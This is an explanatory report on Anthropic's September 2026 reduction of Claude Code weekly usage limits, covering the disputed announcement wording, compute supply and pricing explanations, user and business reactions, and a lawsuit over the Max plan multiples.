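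Neither article quotes Anthropic on this point or says where the company gave the explanation. The two posts, which Reece copied in full on the day, contain no such explanation. An employee may have given the reason in another reply or in a statement to reporters, or the writers may have inferred it from the August 18 warning about tight capacity.

The two versions also differ slightly, because a company can run a stable service today and still doubt that it can sustain the same allowance next year. Limited capacity is a plausible explanation for the cut, but without a traceable statement, it can't safely be attributed to Anthropic.

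### Criticism of the wording

Reece called the announcement "the most convoluted way possible" to present a change in limits, and needed several readings to see that it was bad news. Some people were confused because they missed the reply, but Reece had both posts.

Many readers probably missed the 17% figure. By September 4 the main post had 5.4 million views, according to paddo. X users added a Community Note to the post. Users write these notes to add context, and X displays a note once contributors who tend to disagree have rated it helpful. According to Notebookcheck, Anthropic had tucked the 17% figure away in the reply, and users wanted to warn people who saw only the main post.

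paddo quotes Hacker News commenters who called the announcement "doublespeak" and "a straightforward lie". claudenews argued that the only number that matters to users is the one they see in practice, so a permanent increase that leaves them with less is not an improvement in any normal sense. The headline of *Kuriozalna promocja Anthropic* (2026), in the Polish magazine PC Format, put the "increase" in quotation marks and called it embarrassing.

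Saini's headline gave the percentage increase rather than the cut, as did the Chinese technology site IT之家's *9 月 14 日起，Pro / Max / Team 用户 Claude Code 标准周限额永久 +25%* (2026). The AI Downside's blog post *Claude Code’s ‘25% Bigger’ Weekly Limits Are a 17% Cut* (2026) accused Anthropic of leading with the increase and burying the reduction.

| Outlet | Date | Change in the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Saini, The Mac Observer | August 29 | 25% rise |
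| Notebookcheck | August 29 | 25% rise with a "17% catch" |
| IT之家 | August 30 | 25% rise |
| The AI Downside | August 31 | 17% cut |
| Le Monde Informatique | September 16 | 17% cut |

Saini's headline was misleading about the coming change to users' limits, but the article clearly stated the 17% reduction and listed the old, current and new levels.

Saini and PC Format embedded Anthropic's main post without the reply, so readers saw the company's own announcement of an increase but learned of the cut from the journalists. PC Format and Notebookcheck described users quickly calculating the cut themselves, although Anthropic had published the result.

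### The reply that both numbers were true

paddo's defense of Anthropic is that a lie needs a false statement and the announcement did not contain one. Anthropic calculated the 17% itself and published it in the same thread, in the same minute, as the 25%. In paddo's words, the cut was "not hidden" but "under-promoted". Le Monde Informatique also concluded that both readings were true.

Anthropic's account is factually accurate, since 125 units is more than the standard 100 and less than the summer's 150. Readers could work out the cut from the main post, where Anthropic said the 50% increase would last only until September 14. Anthropic also had some basis for calling the new level a rise, because it had promised only a return to the standard limit in the promotion's terms.

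The claim to be "raising" limits could mislead because it was true only of the standard limit, which no subscriber on the covered plans had at the time. None of them saw their weekly limit go up on September 14. A subscriber who skimmed the main post and applied the 25% to their current allowance would have expected 187.5 units a week, 50% more than the 125 they got.

Anthropic also didn't need a separate post to announce the cut. The main post is about 200 characters long, and even a basic X account can use 280, so a sentence such as "That is 17% less than today" would have fit.

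paddo largely agrees with this criticism. The same article calls the framing a mistake, because a product with usage limits depends on customers trusting the numbers, and it offers a better version. Anthropic could have said that the boost would end on September 13, that it was keeping half permanently, that this meant 17% less than today, and what a week would look like on each plan. paddo expected that version to get fewer views and no Community Note.

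The accusation of lying is wrong, but the main post was misleading on its own. Although the thread stated the cut plainly, subscribers who saw only the main post, or an article that embedded it, had to work out the cut themselves or rely on someone else to point it out.

### Whether Anthropic deleted an earlier version

paddo's defense also depends on the order of events, which is in dispute. According to The AI Downside, Anthropic first announced the change as an increase, then deleted the post and published a clarified version that spelled out the cut. The software company MindStudio gives a similar account in MindStudio's *Claude Code's September Rate Limit Change Is a Cut*. On August 29, claudenews was already referring to "the deleted thread and follow-up clarification".

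The AI Downside cites the technology news site BleepingComputer for the deletion, and claudenews cites only that site's report, "Anthropic is cutting Claude Code's current weekly limits by 17%". The three accounts are therefore not independent.

paddo checked the account and rejected the story. The original post was still up, with its Community Note, and the 17% figure was in the next post with the same timestamp. From this paddo concluded that Anthropic had not corrected anything.

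X builds the time of posting into each post's identification number, and the number in the link that Saini embedded puts the surviving post at 16:47 UTC on August 29. Saini's article appeared 58 minutes later and already attributed the 17% reduction to Anthropic. PC Format embedded the same post on August 31. This supports paddo on two points: the main post stayed up, and Anthropic published the reduction within an hour of it.

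Anthropic could still have posted an earlier thread, deleted it and replaced it with the two posts that survive. If so, it did this before 16:47 UTC, and the post that paddo took for the original was the replacement. Both paddo and BleepingComputer could then have correctly described what they saw. A screenshot or archived copy of a post from before that time would settle the question.

Whether there was an earlier thread matters mainly for how much credit Anthropic deserves for disclosing the cut. If there wasn't one, the company volunteered the 17% figure from the start. If there was one without the figure, Anthropic added it only on the second attempt, and still led with the rise.

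## Whether scarce compute or subscription pricing explains the cut

Anthropic announced the cut without giving a reason. The company may have lacked the compute (the chips, data centers and power that run its models) to keep serving the promotional limit, or it may have wanted subscribers to pay more for each unit of usage. Some evidence supports each explanation, and the two overlap, because a company short of compute has good reason to limit usage by the customers who pay least for it.

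### The Lambda deal

At the start of September, a few days after Anthropic announced the cut, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had signed a $35 billion deal with Lambda, a cloud provider whose backers include the chipmaker Nvidia. A source confirmed the deal to Reuters, according to Outlook Business. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Turner's *Anthropic Strikes $35bn Lambda Compute Deal*.

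According to Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia* (2026), Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that moved into data centers, is developing the data center site in Nueces County, Texas, and Nvidia will lease it for 15 years. Lambda will install chips that Nvidia buys and provide the computing power to Anthropic for six years. The site should supply about 350 megawatts (MW) of electrical power, which is how the industry measures data center capacity.

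None of these reports gives a delivery date, and the site was at an early stage that summer. The Financial Times identified Nvidia as the tenant of Hut 8's one-gigawatt Beacon Point campus, according to Outlook Business. On June 8, *Beacon Point AI*, a local television report (Hofmann, 2026), still described the campus as planned. Hut 8 (2026) closed $4.25 billion of financing for the project the next day, and on November 4 it reported only that its contracted projects were advancing toward delivery.

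On December 1, Hut 8 signed a lease for another site, of about 200 MW, that already had a working grid connection. It still expected to need four to seven months, finishing in the second quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out*. If Beacon Point took as long from the start of September, it could not have helped Claude Code users before January.

A signed contract adds no capacity until someone finishes the building, connects the power and installs the chips. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power, permits and a working connection, and says delays could lead to usage limits.

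The Lambda deal therefore can't have eased any shortage in September, and there is no evidence that it caused the cut. None of the reports on the deal mentions the new limit, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* told readers not to expect their subscriptions to change because of it. Anthropic probably knew about the deal when it announced the cut on August 29, since contracts of this size take time to negotiate, but expecting more capacity would be a reason to keep limits high. At most, the same expected shortage may have led to both the deal and the cut.

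### Capacity that arrived before the cut

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX in May had a much faster effect. It covered all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic expected access to more than 300 MW within the month, and said this would directly improve capacity for Pro and Max subscribers. It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limit on the day it announced the deal, and credited the increase partly to the deal.

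Colossus 1 and the Lambda site are about the same size, but Anthropic could start using Colossus 1 within weeks. The table shows when Anthropic expected capacity from its main deals, based on its announcements and press reports on Nscale and Lambda.

| Supplier | Size of deal | When capacity was due |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Colossus 1 | More than 300 MW | May 2026 |
| Amazon | Up to 5,000 MW | Some by July 2026, nearly 1,000 MW by the end of 2026 |
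| Google and Broadcom | 5,000 MW | From 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion | No date given |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | No date given |
| Nscale, West Virginia | About 460 MW, $45 billion | No date given |
| Lambda, Texas | About 350 MW, $35 billion | No date given |

Anthropic therefore probably had more compute in September than in early May, before the promotion began. If it was short of compute, that was probably because demand had grown faster than supply.

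The SpaceX agreement also grew into a series of deals, signed between May and October, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It is unclear how much of the later capacity was running by September.

### Signs of a shortage

Anthropic most clearly admitted a shortage in April, before the SpaceX deal, when it announced its expanded agreement with Amazon. It wrote that rapid growth in consumer use "has impacted reliability and performance" for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours. A spokesperson similarly described "extraordinary demand" in Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026).

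That spring, users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and some observers suspected that Anthropic was saving compute. According to Fortune (2026), the company instead traced the decline to three engineering mistakes of its own and reset all subscribers' usage limits.

Demand kept growing over the summer. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Revenue is an imperfect measure of compute use, because prices and efficiency also change, but growth that fast could have used up the SpaceX capacity within months. On August 18, Anthropic warned that capacity might become tight.

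Growth then slowed. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls this weak by the company's standards and mainly blames stronger competition and models that users disliked. If that is right, demand in September may have been lower than Anthropic expected when it issued the warning. But a chip shortage would also slow growth, so the slowdown doesn't rule one out.

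The warning and the growth figures make a shortage plausible. Confirming it would require figures on how much of Anthropic's capacity was in use in August or September, which the company has not published.

### The price of a unit

On a flat subscription, a lower limit works like a price increase. The cut made each unit 20% more expensive (150/125) for subscribers who use the full allowance, but the increase is smaller or zero for those who use less. The table shows the cost per unit on the $200 plan (about $46.15 a week) for subscribers who want different amounts.

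| Units wanted per week | Price per unit, promotion | Price per unit, September | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $0.77 | $0.77 | None |
| 135 | $0.34 | $0.37 | 8% |
| 150 | $0.31 | $0.37 | 20% |

Light users still pay the most per unit, as they did before the cut. To raise the heaviest users' price per unit by the same amount without changing the limit, Anthropic would have had to charge $240 a month. The subscriber who uses 60 units would also have paid that higher fee, but is not affected by the lower limit.

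paddo argues that the allowance is the only price Anthropic can easily change on a flat plan, because the fee is public and hard to move. On this view every decision about limits is a pricing decision, including the increases in May. The arithmetic supports this as a description of what the cut did. It doesn't tell us why Anthropic made it, since a company that had simply run out of chips would have raised the price per unit in exactly the same way.

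### The gap between subscriptions and API rates

Heavy subscribers pay far less per token than customers on API rates, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to limit their usage. paddo cites a Hacker News commenter who pays $800 a month for several Max 20x accounts and estimates that the tokens they use would cost about $12,000 at API rates, or 15 times the fee. This is one user's estimate, and paddo allows that the true multiple might be closer to eight.

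If the commenter was using the full promotional limit, the same accounts would provide about $10,000 of tokens a month at API rates after the cut. That lowers the ratio of token value to subscription price from 15 to 12.5. If Anthropic wanted to bring subscription prices near API rates, the cut closed only a small part of the gap.

The gap also affects the cost of replacing the lost usage. Buying the missing $2,000 of tokens as usage credits would raise the commenter's monthly bill from $800 to $2,800. Adding a fifth $200 account would raise it to only $1,000 and more than replace the lost usage, because five accounts at the September limit provide 625 units a week, compared with 600 from four at the promotional limit. Someone who wants to keep a single subscription would have to buy usage credits.

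Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argues that AI companies still partly subsidize usage and that pressure from public investors will push prices closer to cost. The article is about business customers, but the argument applies at least as well to the heaviest users on flat-rate plans. Whether Anthropic loses money on them depends on what their tokens cost to produce, which is less than API rates because those include a profit.

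### What the S-1 shows

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before a planned public offering, contains the best available figures on its costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue was $16.28 billion, a cost of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

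Applying that average to the commenter's accounts gives a rough idea of whether Anthropic was losing money on them. The table shows the estimate of 15 times the fee and paddo's lower multiple of eight. Both assume the accounts were using the full promotional limit.

| | Promotion | From September 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $800 | $800 |
| Tokens at API rates, 15 times the fee | $12,000 | $10,000 |
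| Estimated cost of serving them | $1,770 | $1,470 |
| Tokens at API rates, eight times the fee | $6,400 | $5,330 |
| Estimated cost of serving them | $940 | $790 |

At the higher multiple, Anthropic loses money on these accounts with or without the cut, while at the lower one the cut takes them from a small loss to about break-even. The average cost may not apply to Claude Code. These accounts are also among the heaviest users, so most subscribers are probably profitable. But the calculation shows how a cut of one sixth could affect whether Anthropic makes money on heavy users, even though they would still pay far less per token than API prices.

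The savings were small for Anthropic as a whole. Even if subscribers had accounted for the entire $2.4 billion cost and had all used the full promotional limit, cutting their usage by a sixth would have saved $400 million over half a year, or about 2.5% of revenue. The true figure must be much lower, because customers who pay by use account for part of that cost and many subscribers never reach the limit. Usage has grown since June, but so has revenue.

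Anthropic's overall finances don't suggest that it needed the money either. Forlini reports that it had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense. *Anthropic S-1*, an analysis Hetzscholdt (2026) wrote with ChatGPT, gives an operating profit of $974 million for that quarter, or 8% of revenue. Mowshowitz puts its cash on hand at $131 billion.

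Anthropic's half-year loss can't explain the cut, because the company paid out no cash for it. 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes, a form of debt that investors could exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz also reports that cash flow for the half year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

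In the filing, Anthropic describes access to compute as a serious risk. In passages Forlini quotes, it wrote that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" and that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it in AI, could put their own needs first. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these passages don't show that Anthropic was short of compute in September. They also cover the business as a whole and don't mention Claude Code's limits.

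The filing also shows that Anthropic has to pay for much of its future compute whether or not customers use it. Kahn puts its cloud commitments at a minimum of $475 billion, and its total commitments, including chip leases, at up to $750 billion. This complicates the pricing motive because leaving paid-for chips idle saves little, so Anthropic gains from limiting subscribers only if it has a better use for the capacity.

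### Who gets the capacity

Anthropic has at least two better uses for the compute. One is serving enterprise customers who pay by use. They provided about 80% of its revenue, or $13.1 billion, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic earns more from an hour of chip time spent on them than from an hour spent on a subscriber near the limit of a flat-rate plan.

Anthropic also uses computing capacity to develop new models. Kahn reports that it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the half year, four times what it spent on serving customers. According to Forlini, the company has software that assigns work to different kinds of chips across its cloud providers, so it can probably move some capacity between research and serving customers. A shortage for subscribers is therefore partly Anthropic's choice, since it could have kept the promotional limit by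 giving research slightly less capacity.

The two explanations are difficult to separate because the cost of serving a heavy subscriber depends on whether chips are scarce. Such a subscriber costs Anthropic little beyond electricity if chips are plentiful, but takes capacity from research or a higher-paying customer if they are scarce. The September cut applied only to flat-fee plans, while customers on API rates kept paying for as much as they used, as one would expect if Anthropic were rationing scarce chips by price.

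Some details of the cut fit a compute shortage better than a pricing problem. Within 11 days in August, Anthropic went from hoping to keep the whole increase to keeping half of it. Forecasts of demand and delivery dates can change that quickly, while the gap between subscription and API prices had existed all summer. Anthropic also repeatedly extended the promotion for short periods, which suggests it was waiting to see how much capacity it would have.

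Other details fit pricing better. Compute shortages are worst at busy hours, but in September Anthropic lowered the weekly limit, which also restricts use at night and on weekends, when demand is lower. Anthropic might want those hours for training models, but its old rule reducing session limits on weekday mornings, which it did not bring back, would have relieved crowded mornings more directly.

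Anthropic also made the new limit permanent, although it expected nearly 1,000 MW from Amazon by the end of the year. A company facing a short-term shortage could have extended the promotion at 25% and reconsidered in the winter. But a company has to be able to sustain a permanent limit even if deliveries are late or demand jumps, so a cautious one might have chosen 125 units because of capacity alone.

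Neither scarce compute nor subscription pricing explains why Anthropic stopped at 125 units. Under the promotion's terms, it could have returned to 100 units, which would have freed more compute and raised the price per unit by 50% instead of 20%. Fear of losing subscribers to competitors is a likely reason, though Anthropic has not said so.

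## How developers and businesses responded

Most accounts of how Claude Code users responded to their limits date from late August, before the cut took effect on September 14. They come from forum comments and personal blogs, so they show how some people rationed their usage or moved work elsewhere, but not how many did so after the cut.

### Rationing the week

Vonk was preparing for a lower limit before Anthropic announced one. Vonk was saving heavy jobs for just after the weekly reset and had started checking Claude Code's `/usage` screen at the beginning of the week instead of when an agent got stuck. Because the promotion was then due to end on August 31, Vonk also looked for heavy jobs worth running before that date.

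Developers who check the usage bar early in the week can see whether they are using their limit too quickly. A developer who spreads the September limit of 125 units evenly over seven days uses about 14% of it a day. One who keeps up a summer pace of 150 units a week uses about 17% a day. After two days, their bar is at 34% instead of 29%, and they have five days left to slow down.

Someone who, like Vonk, kept essential jobs within the standard limit and used the other 50 units for experiments could still run all the essential jobs after September 14, but had only half the previous allowance for experiments.

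Scheduling heavy work after a reset makes sure that the long job gets finished, although it does not add to the allowance. Any shortage then falls on the work left for the end of the week, which suits a developer whose remaining tasks are small enough to do by hand.

Switching to a smaller model makes the weekly allowance last longer. If the smaller model uses half as many units for the same task, a developer who needs to save 25 of 150 units could move a third of their work to it. The saving disappears if the smaller model needs two attempts at each task. Subscribers have to work out the real saving from their own progress bars.

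### Moving work to Codex

The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collected Hacker News comments from the week before the announcement. Several came from people moving to Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent. One user, roamerz, had a project to finish but used up the limit "in about 10 minutes", subscribed to Codex's $200 plan and dropped from Claude Max to Pro. Another, jmaker, complained that a simple task used up Claude Pro within an hour.

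The September cut can't have caused these users' complaints, because they made them while the weekly limit was still 50% above standard. They may not even have been complaining about the weekly limit. The AI Downside assumes that roamerz used up a weekly allowance in ten minutes, but roamerz wrote only "my limit", and an allowance that runs out that fast is more likely to be the five-hour one, which the cut did not change. Commenters also gave other reasons for leaving AI coding tools, including refusals, unannounced model changes and unreliable desktop apps.

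凤凰网's *Claude Code额度“明升实降”* (2026), published the day after the announcement, described users who were considering leaving for OpenAI's and Google's models because of the cut. One subscriber, who was waiting to see the coming 5.1 series of Claude models, wrote that there would be no reason to keep subscribing unless they were extraordinarily strong.

Others could shift work without cancelling. paddo described professionals who pay for three or four AI plans and are loyal to none, and expected the cut to push them to use their existing Codex plans more. A developer with 150 units of work could keep 125 on Claude Code and do the rest on Codex. Anthropic would still collect the full fee at first, but it could lose the subscription later if the developer finds that Codex can handle the other 125 units too.

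paddo gives no figures for how common this is among individuals, but many businesses did pay both companies. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* is based on the spending of US businesses that use Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software. In January 2026, 19.5% of them paid Anthropic and 35.9% paid OpenAI, while 46.8% paid for any AI at all. The first two shares add up to 55.4%, so at least 8.6% of the businesses must have been paying both.

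Another option is to give up flat-rate plans. The Hacker News user johnnyApplePRNG wrote that neither Claude's nor Codex's limits "can be trusted" and recommended paying for API use in full. Subscribers who switch can see what each task costs, but heavy users could pay many times the subscription fee for the same work.

Developers who switch tools can also run into usage limits there. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), which reviews forum posts from late September and early October, found people complaining about running out of usage on several rival services. A subscriber to the $200 plan for Cursor, an AI code editor, said that one small task with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model used about 21% of the monthly quota. According to TokenPlans, the complaints were loudest about plans that charge API rates against a fixed dollar allowance. A developer who leaves Claude Code for such a plan but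 keeps using Claude models could easily end up with less usage.

### Users who thought the cut was fair

The AI Downside reported that some users defended Anthropic because the company had always called the 50% increase temporary. They considered the end of a promotion different from a product downgrade.

A 凤凰网 report also supports this view. It says the Anthropic team thanked users for cooperating during a period of testing and said it had been working out how much service it could sustainably provide. This statement is probably why news reports attributed the new limit to sustainable capacity. If the summer was a test, a permanent limit between the old level and the promotional one was a reasonable result. But Anthropic had advertised a promotion, and subscribers who planned their work around it had little reason to think they were taking part in a test.

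There is no way to tell from forum posts how many users agreed. Subscribers who lost nothing had little reason to comment.

### The choice for a team

Le Monde Informatique pointed out two days after the cut that a team that had planned around the promotional limit had to use Claude Code less, wait more or buy more capacity. Such a team needs 20% more than its current allowance to do the same work.

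Suppose a company has ten developers on Team plan Premium seats, which cost $125 each a month. In the summer, each developer used all 150 units a week, for a total of 1,500. The same ten seats now provide 1,250 a week.

| Choice | Monthly bill | Time to do ten weeks of summer work |
|---|---|---|
| Do less | $1,250 | 10 weeks, with a sixth of the work dropped |
| Wait for resets | $1,250 | 12 weeks |
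| Give seats to two more developers | $1,500 | 10 weeks |
| Buy usage credits | About $2,900 to $4,400 | 10 weeks |

If the team waits, it pays subscription fees for two more weeks before the project is finished. That adds 20% to the project's fees, the same as adding two seats.

The extra seats help only if two more people can take on some of the work, because members of a Team plan cannot share allowances. A company might employ people who could run some of the jobs, but it would not hire two developers to get 250 units a week. If some of its employees already have seats and use little of their allowance, giving them work costs nothing extra.

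The figure for usage credits is rough. It assumes that a full promotional allowance was worth 8 to 15 times the subscription fee at API rates, a range based on one heavy user of the $200 individual plan. If so, replacing the missing sixth with credits would cost $170 to $310 per developer per month. That would more than double the Claude bill, but it is probably less than a day's pay for a US software developer. Many employers would therefore do better to buy credits than to leave developers waiting, provided they set a spending cap.

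A team on Standard seats, at $25 each, has a cheaper option. A Premium seat allows five times as much use per session as a Standard seat. If the same multiple applies to the weekly limit, upgrading one developer for another $100 a month adds 500 units on the Standard seat's scale, twice the 250 that ten Standard seats lost together. But that developer would have to run the jobs that exceed everyone else's limits.

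### Spending data on businesses

No named company seems to have said publicly how it responded to the September cut. In May, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* cited a report by The Information that Uber, ServiceNow and other companies had already spent their AI token budgets for the year. Their spending shows how quickly agents can run up a bill, but the budgets ran out months before the cut, for reasons unrelated to weekly limits.

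The best spending data also comes from before the cut. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 43.8% of US businesses in its data paid Anthropic in August, up 0.34 percentage points from July. OpenAI's share rose by 0.09 points to 39.8%. Anthropic announced the new limit on August 29, too late to affect that month's spending much.

Ramp also found that among the 1% of firms that spend most on AI, median spending fell 9.7%, from $7,976 per employee in July to $7,205 in August. Ramp suggests summer holidays and falling token prices as reasons, and warns that figures for such a small group are volatile. The August median is 36 times the price of Anthropic's $200 plan, so most of that spending must have been on something other than flat-rate seats, and the weekly limit probably matters little to these firms.

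Some businesses were already using cheaper models. Ramp had heard from companies that made a standard model the default for all staff because it performed well and cost less. The most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI had fallen to 45% of token use, from a peak of 53% in August. The businesses that switched were trying to save money, but a team could also use cheaper models to fit its work within the September limit.

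### Rivals' offers from May to September

OpenAI had used an unpopular change at Anthropic to attract customers before. In May 2026, Anthropic again allowed subscribers to use their plans with third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw, but that usage would draw on a separate monthly credit instead of the plan's ordinary limits. Axios reported that the replies to an X post about the rules by Noah Zweben, a Claude Code product manager, were full of criticism. Some commenters called the change "gaslighting" and said they were switching to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two free months of Codex for new business customers.

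The two companies' decisions coincided again in July, when Anthropic extended the 50% increase and access to its Fable 5 model by less than a week, and OpenAI temporarily removed one of Codex's usage limits, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic had limited Fable 5 because it was unsure of demand and how much compute it would have. To Willison, OpenAI seemed confident it would not have to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, in the same way.

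On the weekend of the August 29 announcement, OpenAI reset the usage of everyone paying for Codex or a related product, ChatGPT Work. The head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, said the team had read thousands of user reports and fixed bugs that were wasting people's allowances. The same allowance would now go 10% to 50% further, depending on how someone used Codex.

A commenter quoted by 凤凰网 said it was clear which of the two companies knew how to look after developers. But the reset was a one-time benefit that helped subscribers who had used most of their weekly allowance and gave almost nothing to those who had just started a new week. The fixes were worth more over time, although they only stopped Codex from wasting usage that people had already paid for.

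It is also unclear whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. 凤凰网 describes Sottiaux's "reset button" as a running joke among Codex users, which suggests that resets were common. Unlike the free months in May, this reset went to existing customers, so it helped only those Claude Code users who were already paying OpenAI.

No offers in September seem to have been aimed specifically at Claude Code users who lost part of their allowance. Ramp reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced a series of price cuts around that time. Its index of what businesses pay per million tokens had fallen 41% since March, to $0.68. Cheaper tokens help customers who pay by use, and can help subscribers who buy usage credits if the cuts cover the models they use.

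Some OpenAI customers were also unhappy. TokenPlans quotes a complaint about OpenAI's Pro plan: "Same price, half the usage". The site does not treat forum claims about limits as verified, so the complaint doesn't establish that OpenAI halved the plan's usage.

### No count of cancellations

No one seems to have published a count of cancellations linked to the September cut. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue doesn't show how many customers cancelled, because the quarter included only 17 days under the new limit and most of the company's revenue comes from enterprise customers.

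None of the complaints that TokenPlans quoted on October 7 was about a Claude plan. This is weak evidence that anger over the cut faded quickly. TokenPlans keeps at most two quotes for each provider or plan and replaces older ones, so it could have dropped complaints from September. It also says that its collection is not a survey and reflects the loudest voices.

Customers also threatened to switch during the May dispute, but the share of businesses paying Anthropic in Ramp's data rose from 19.5% in January to 43.8% in August. OpenAI's share grew by only about four percentage points over the same period. This is a reason to be cautious about taking threats to switch as a sign that customers will leave. However, businesses may behave differently from individual developers, and some customers could have left in May while many more joined.

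Even an exact count of cancellations would understate the business Anthropic lost, because it would exclude users like roamerz, who moved to a $200 Codex plan but still pays Anthropic $20 a month.

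## What "5x" and "20x" meant, and the October 2026 plan changes

Until October 30, 2026, Anthropic named its two larger individual plans after multiples of Pro. A Max 20x subscriber got 20 times Pro's usage in each five-hour session, but only six to ten times as much in a week, depending on which of Anthropic's figures one uses. Subscribers were already suing over the difference when Anthropic announced the September cut.

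The cut left these ratios unchanged, but it lowered the limits of people who already thought they were getting less than they had paid for. Suppose Pro's standard weekly limit is 100 units. In September, Pro's actual limit fell from 150 units to 125, and the $200 plan's limit, which was ten times as high, fell from 1,500 to 1,250. A subscriber who took "20x" to mean 20 times Pro's new weekly limit would have expected 2,500 units, a shortfall five times the size of the cut.

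### The weekly multiples

The first weekly multiples come from Anthropic's July 2025 estimates of the hours of Sonnet 4 use on each plan. The low ends of the ranges give 140/40, or 3.5, for Max 5x and 240/40, or 6, for Max 20x. The high ends give the same multiples.

| Plan | Usage per session, compared with Pro | Per week, from the July 2025 hours | Per week, as stated after October 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
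| Max 5x, now Max | 5 times | 3.5 times | 5 times |
| Max 20x, now Ultra | 20 times | 6 times | 10 times |

It is unclear why the last two columns differ. The 2026 changes to the weekly limits can't explain it, since each change was the same percentage on every plan, and renaming the plans didn't affect the limits. Anthropic may have raised the larger plans' limits relative to Pro's at some other time, or the 2025 estimates, which were broad ranges for one model, may never have matched the limits closely.

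The two sets of figures roughly agree on how much more weekly usage a subscriber got by moving from the $100 plan to the $200 plan. The hours imply 1.7 times as much and the later ratios imply twice as much, while the plan names suggested four times as much. One subscriber who made the move calculated from usage logs an increase of 1.4 to 2.5 times.

Anthropic's checkout page advertised the $200 Max 20x plan with the words "Save 50%". That was correct for session limits, where the plan cost $10 per Pro-sized allowance, compared with $20 on Max 5x. For weekly limits, based on the 2025 hours, Max 20x cost about $33 per Pro-sized allowance and Max 5x about $29, so the larger plan was more expensive for the same amount of use. At the ratios Anthropic now publishes, Pro, Max and Ultra all cost $20 per Pro-sized weekly allowance.

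### Kahn's lawsuit

On June 14, 2026, Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C., filed a proposed class action against Anthropic in the federal court for the Northern District of California (case 3:26-cv-05763). He is not the journalist Kahn who reported on Anthropic's S-1. *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (Kahn, 2026) alleges that the sales pages led buyers to expect 5 or 20 times Pro's usage over a month, or at least over a week.

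Kahn subscribed to Pro in June 2025, moved to Max 5x in January 2026 and to Max 20x on April 21. According to the complaint, Kahn upgraded both times because of the advertised multiples, and the second time also because of the promised saving. Within weeks of the second upgrade, Kahn was running into the weekly limit and found that one fully used five-hour session could take 15% of the week's allowance.

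The complaint gives no date for that observation, which matters because Anthropic doubled the session limit on May 6 and a week later began a promotion that raised the weekly limit by 50%. If Kahn measured the 15% before May 6, a full session would have taken 30% of the weekly limit after the doubling and 20% once the promotion began. If Kahn measured it during the promotion, the same session would take 18% of the September limit.

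The complaint's main evidence is the July 2025 hours. Kahn notes that Anthropic emailed subscribers only the figures for their own plan, so nobody could work out the ratios from a single email. News sites soon published all three sets, though someone choosing a plan had no particular reason to look for them.

Kahn also argues that Max 20x provided only six to eight times Pro's weekly usage of Opus 4. This figure is weaker because Anthropic never estimated Opus hours for Pro, so Kahn assumes that Pro subscribers got a fifth of the Max 5x hours, or 3 to 7 a week. That assumption favors Anthropic. If Pro subscribers got the same fraction of Max 5x's hours for Opus as they did for Sonnet, they would have had about 4 to 10 hours a week, and Max 20x would have provided only four to six times as much.

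The proposed class covers people in the United States who bought either Max plan on Anthropic's website or in its desktop app since April 9, 2025. In the first months of that period, before the weekly limit began in August 2025, a Max 20x subscriber who kept filling five-hour sessions could get 20 times as much usage as a Pro subscriber doing the same. If the names became misleading, they did so when Anthropic added the weekly limit, which did not follow the same multiples.

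### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026), a legal news report from September 1, the company argued that its terms clearly referred to extra usage per session and would not have misled a reasonable consumer. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reported that later that month the company argued the subscribers were ignoring what it had actually promised.

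The first argument has some support. On a 2025 help page, Anthropic used the words "per session" for both plans and reserved the right to add weekly or monthly caps. Someone who read the page before buying would have had a fair idea of what the multiples meant.

The second argument is about a slightly different complaint. Anthropic may never have promised a fixed number of tokens or hours, but "20x more usage than Pro" is a ratio, which it could have kept no matter how often it changed Pro's allowance.

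### What the court decided

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on November 6 that part of the case could go ahead. Tse called the advertising "plausibly misleading" in the *Order on Motion to Dismiss*. Subscribers pay by the month, so they could reasonably expect the multiple to apply to a month's use.

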